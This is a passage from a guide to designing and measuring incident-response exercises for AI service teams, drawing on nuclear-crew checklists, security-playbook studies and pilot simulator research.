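Suppose 20 of the 66 pairs meet at least one of these conditions. The team could rank those 20 by how much harm they would do and how likely the two faults are to occur together, for instance because the same release could cause both. Testing the top ten would take 75 person-hours.

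This method finds only the difficulties that engineers can anticipate, so the team should also test a few of the other 46 pairs at random. If five of those 46 would mislead responders, a random sample of four has a 38 percent chance of including at least one. Three rounds of four, with new pairs each time, raise the chance to 80 percent. Testing groups of three can mostly wait until responders handle the pairs well.

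### The Cognitive Demands Checklist

The same two faults can be easy or hard to find, depending on when their symptoms appear and what else is happening. Roth and colleagues used what they had learned from nuclear crews to write a Cognitive Demands Checklist, partly to help design and classify training scenarios. It contains eight questions about a scenario and lists factors that help or hinder people at each point. The table gives the main hindrances, with invented examples from the shop.

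| Question | What makes it harder | Example in an AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Will responders notice the abnormal reading? | It has no alarm, other alarms sound at the same time, or another fault or action masks it | A switch to a backup model keeps the error rate flat |
| Will they interpret it correctly? | A known fault, a recent event or their own action explains part of it, or only one person sees a vital clue | A prompt release accounts for some of the complaints |
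| Will they choose the right procedure? | The sign appears after the step that checks for it, disappears before that step, or requires judgement | A restart clears the error before an engineer checks for it |
| Will they act in time? | Other jobs are more urgent, or the action has to wait for something else | Nobody can test the cache until a rollback finishes |
| Will they follow the instruction? | It conflicts with another goal, delay seems harmless, or its wording is ambiguous | Turning off refunds also delays valid ones |
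| Will they carry it out correctly? | The step has complicated logic, the controls look alike, or several people must coordinate | The test and live settings pages look the same |
| Will they notice a mistake? | Colleagues are too busy to check, or the system gives little feedback | A command reports success but reaches only half the servers |
| Can they recover from it? | The damage is permanent, or there is very little time | Someone empties the cache without copying it |

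A team can use the checklist to make an exercise harder one difficulty at a time. For example, it might give two groups of responders the same pair of faults and add a harmless prompt release for only one group. If only that group misses the second fault, the release may have distracted them, though the groups may also differ in skill. If the team adds five difficulties at once, it will learn little about which one mattered.

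The checklist does not weight the factors, so counting ticks won't show how hard a scenario is. Roth and colleagues suggest using it to find situations that may lead to mistakes, then examining those more closely, for instance by running crews through them in a simulator.

### Running an exercise

An exercise with two faults needs some preparation, because the organisers have to know what each fault does by itself:

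1. Cause each fault alone on a test copy of the service with simulated customers, and record the readings.
2. Cause both together with nobody responding. If a symptom from step 1 disappears, one fault is masking the other.
3. Bring in responders who don't know which faults to expect or how many there are, and give them the usual alerts and runbook.
4. Start the second fault at a planned moment, such as just before the first repair takes effect.
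5. Let the responders decide when to close the incident, and tell them the answer only afterwards.

Some exercises should have only one fault. Otherwise, responders will learn to always expect a second, and may keep searching for it in real incidents after they have fully fixed the problem. They could also score well in the exercises by naming a second fault every time.

When responders miss a fault, the organisers need to find out whether the problem was the runbook or how the responders used it. If they followed the steps correctly and still missed the fault, the runbook needs changing. If they skipped a step that would have revealed it, they may need more practice, or the step may be hard to understand. After revising the runbook, the team should test it with a different pair of faults, or with people who haven't seen the first pair, because responders can find a fault by remembering it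 from the earlier test.

### What to measure

Exercise organisers know which faults they caused and when, so they can measure things that are hard to establish in a real incident. They need more than one measure, because a team could improve on any single one without responding better.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time until harm is contained | From the first harmful answer or action until harm stays below an agreed limit | A team can do well by switching off the whole service |
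| Time to the first correct explanation | From the first alert until someone correctly names a cause, timed separately for each fault | Someone may name the cause among many guesses and then drop it |
| Share of second faults found before closure | Two-fault exercises in which responders find the second fault before closing, divided by all two-fault exercises | It rewards guessing unless organisers also count false reports in single-fault exercises |
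| Harmful actions taken | Actions that increase harm, remove a needed safeguard or destroy evidence | A team that does nothing scores zero |

A single grade can hide these differences. The Flight Safety Foundation describes simulator tests in which airline crews faced an iced-over airspeed system, which disabled the automatic flight controls and briefly gave a false sign of a stall. Evaluators graded each crew from 1 to 5, with 5 for excellent handling and diagnosis. A crew with a middling grade might have flown well without understanding the problem, or understood it but flown badly.

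Many teams track time to resolution, but using this measure alone gives them a reason to close incidents early. Suppose two teams each handle ten incidents in which two faults begin together. Team A closes each incident after 30 minutes and finds three of the ten second faults. Team B takes 50 minutes per incident and finds nine. A missed fault stays active for 240 minutes in all, until new complaints lead to another incident that takes 20 minutes to resolve.

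| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to close the original incident | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Second faults found before closure | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time to resolution, including repeat incidents | 26 minutes | 47 minutes |
| Average time the second fault stayed active | 177 minutes | 69 minutes |

Team A looks almost twice as fast, but its customers had the second fault for more than twice as long. Missing a fault improves the team's average because the fault returns as another short incident. A fairer measure would be the time from the start of the first fault to the repair of the last.

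Ten exercises are enough to reveal gaps in a runbook but not to measure small improvements. If responders find the second fault in eight of ten exercises, the 95 percent confidence interval for their long-run success rate is about 44 to 97 percent.

### How people use security playbooks

Exercises can also show that a playbook is flawed before anyone uses it. In *How Ready is Your Ready?* (2022), Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied playbooks at two organisations that had not used them before. Twelve employees each wrote two playbooks, one for an attacker guessing passwords and one for an attacker using a valid login. They used two published methods, one based on flow charts and the other on NIST's 2012 guide, which leads to more detailed text.

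The employees averaged about 33 minutes with the flow-chart method and 42 minutes with NIST's. Three experts then reviewed the playbooks and judged 11 of the 24 too vague for real incidents. Seven left out necessary tasks, such as checking whether an alert was a false alarm, and one listed steps in an order that could have hindered the response. Most also lacked important information about whom to contact.

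The researchers then tested two of the best playbooks in surprise exercises at one of the organisations. In the first, an employee who was in on the test made 50 attempts to guess the passwords of two accounts. Two experienced staff members noticed within 12 minutes and traced the source within an hour. A junior technician didn't notice for 14 days, although the alert appeared on the technician's dashboard at least 19 times.

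The second exercise used a valid login. An experienced defender resolved it in 65 minutes, but the same junior technician had still not noticed it when the researchers ended the exercise after 11 days. The experienced staff credited their own knowledge more than the playbooks, and one said that at some point "looking at the playbook just slowed me down".

The organisation then added exact commands, clearer titles, a table of contents and notes on whom to inform. It also walked through both scenarios as a group and encouraged junior staff to ask for help. In the third exercise, the junior technician and a colleague who had joined two weeks earlier noticed the attack within five minutes. They finished in 90 and 104 minutes, under the researchers' 140-minute limit.

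This is encouraging but weak evidence for the new playbooks. Only two people took part, and the organisation made all the changes at once. The third exercise also repeated the second one's attack, which the junior technician had already seen. The results are stronger evidence that teams should test whether people notice an alert, because people won't use a playbook if they don't know there is an incident.

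More detail could also do harm in a misleading failure, since exact commands make it easier to carry out the wrong repair quickly. Stevens and colleagues recommend also stating the purpose of every task. An engineer who knows that a rollback is meant to correct answers about sale items can see that it won't fix wrong answers about mattresses.

The surprise exercises had safeguards that an AI team could copy. As soon as participants detected the attack, organisers told them it was an exercise, and they marked every later message as part of an exercise. They also ran the exercises only on days when the organisation was fully staffed. These safeguards reduce the risk of drawing people away from a real incident, but full staffing also makes detection easier than it would be on a quiet weekend. A year later, the organisation had written seven more playbooks and was training with them every month,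 but had not run another surprise exercise.

Each of these exercises involved a single attack. In a checklist based on a July 2026 attack by an AI agent, the security training organisation SANS asks whether teams have run a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through their response to at least two severe incidents in the same week. That would test whether a team has enough people and can set priorities. But the incidents could have separate, obvious symptoms, so a team could pass without having to tell two faults apart.

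### Training for surprise

Familiar drills can give a false impression of readiness, even in airlines, which have had more practice than AI companies at training people for emergencies. The press release *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a simulator experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they were in training, but pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

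The release gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how large the difference was. But the pilots evidently knew the right responses, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in recognising when to use them. Similarly, engineers who know that Tuesday's exercise is about bad prompts practise the repair but not the diagnosis.

An experiment in a Dutch simulator tested whether less predictable practice helps. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated twin-propeller light aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Half repeated each failure and knew in advance what would go wrong. The other half practised the same kinds of failure in a mixed order, with varied timing and wind, and often knew only that something would go wrong. Both groups flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in total.

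The main test was a compound failure in which one engine gradually lost power, the other faltered briefly, and then the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The varied group also found the events easier to understand, by 0.85 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.3 standard deviations.

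These differences are large, but the groups were small. The researchers tested the pilots immediately after practice, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. Group assignment was also not entirely random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance experience.

A second test used a false airspeed reading, which neither group had practised. The varied group identified it in 118 seconds on average and the predictable group in 136, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Varied practice therefore seems to have helped pilots apply what they had learned about uneven engine power to a new situation, but it did not make them clearly better at handling surprises in general. For an AI team, this suggests practising with faults and dependencies from its own service rather than relying on generic exercises about staying calm.

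The pilots with varied practice also took longer to identify some of the failures during practice, so their training would have looked worse if judged on those times alone. An AI team that replaces familiar drills with mixed ones should likewise expect slower responses at first. It should compare the two kinds of training by testing both groups on faults that neither has practised.

The results apply only partly to on-call engineers. Pilots must control an aircraft by hand, sometimes within seconds, while engineers usually read logs and have minutes to decide. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes startle, a rapid bodily reaction to something sudden and intense, from surprise, a response to perceiving something that doesn't match what one expected. Startle can impair thinking for 30 to 60 seconds, which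 is dangerous near the ground but usually matters less in a software incident. Surprise is more relevant to engineers because it can develop slowly and forces people to revise their explanation, as when complaints continue after a rollback that should have stopped them.

AI services also change faster than aircraft, so an exercise based on last year's faults may teach engineers to look for a component that no longer exists. A team can update its list of faults and choose new pairs after each major change. It can also rotate who leads the response, so that the engineer who knows the cache best doesn't solve every cache fault.
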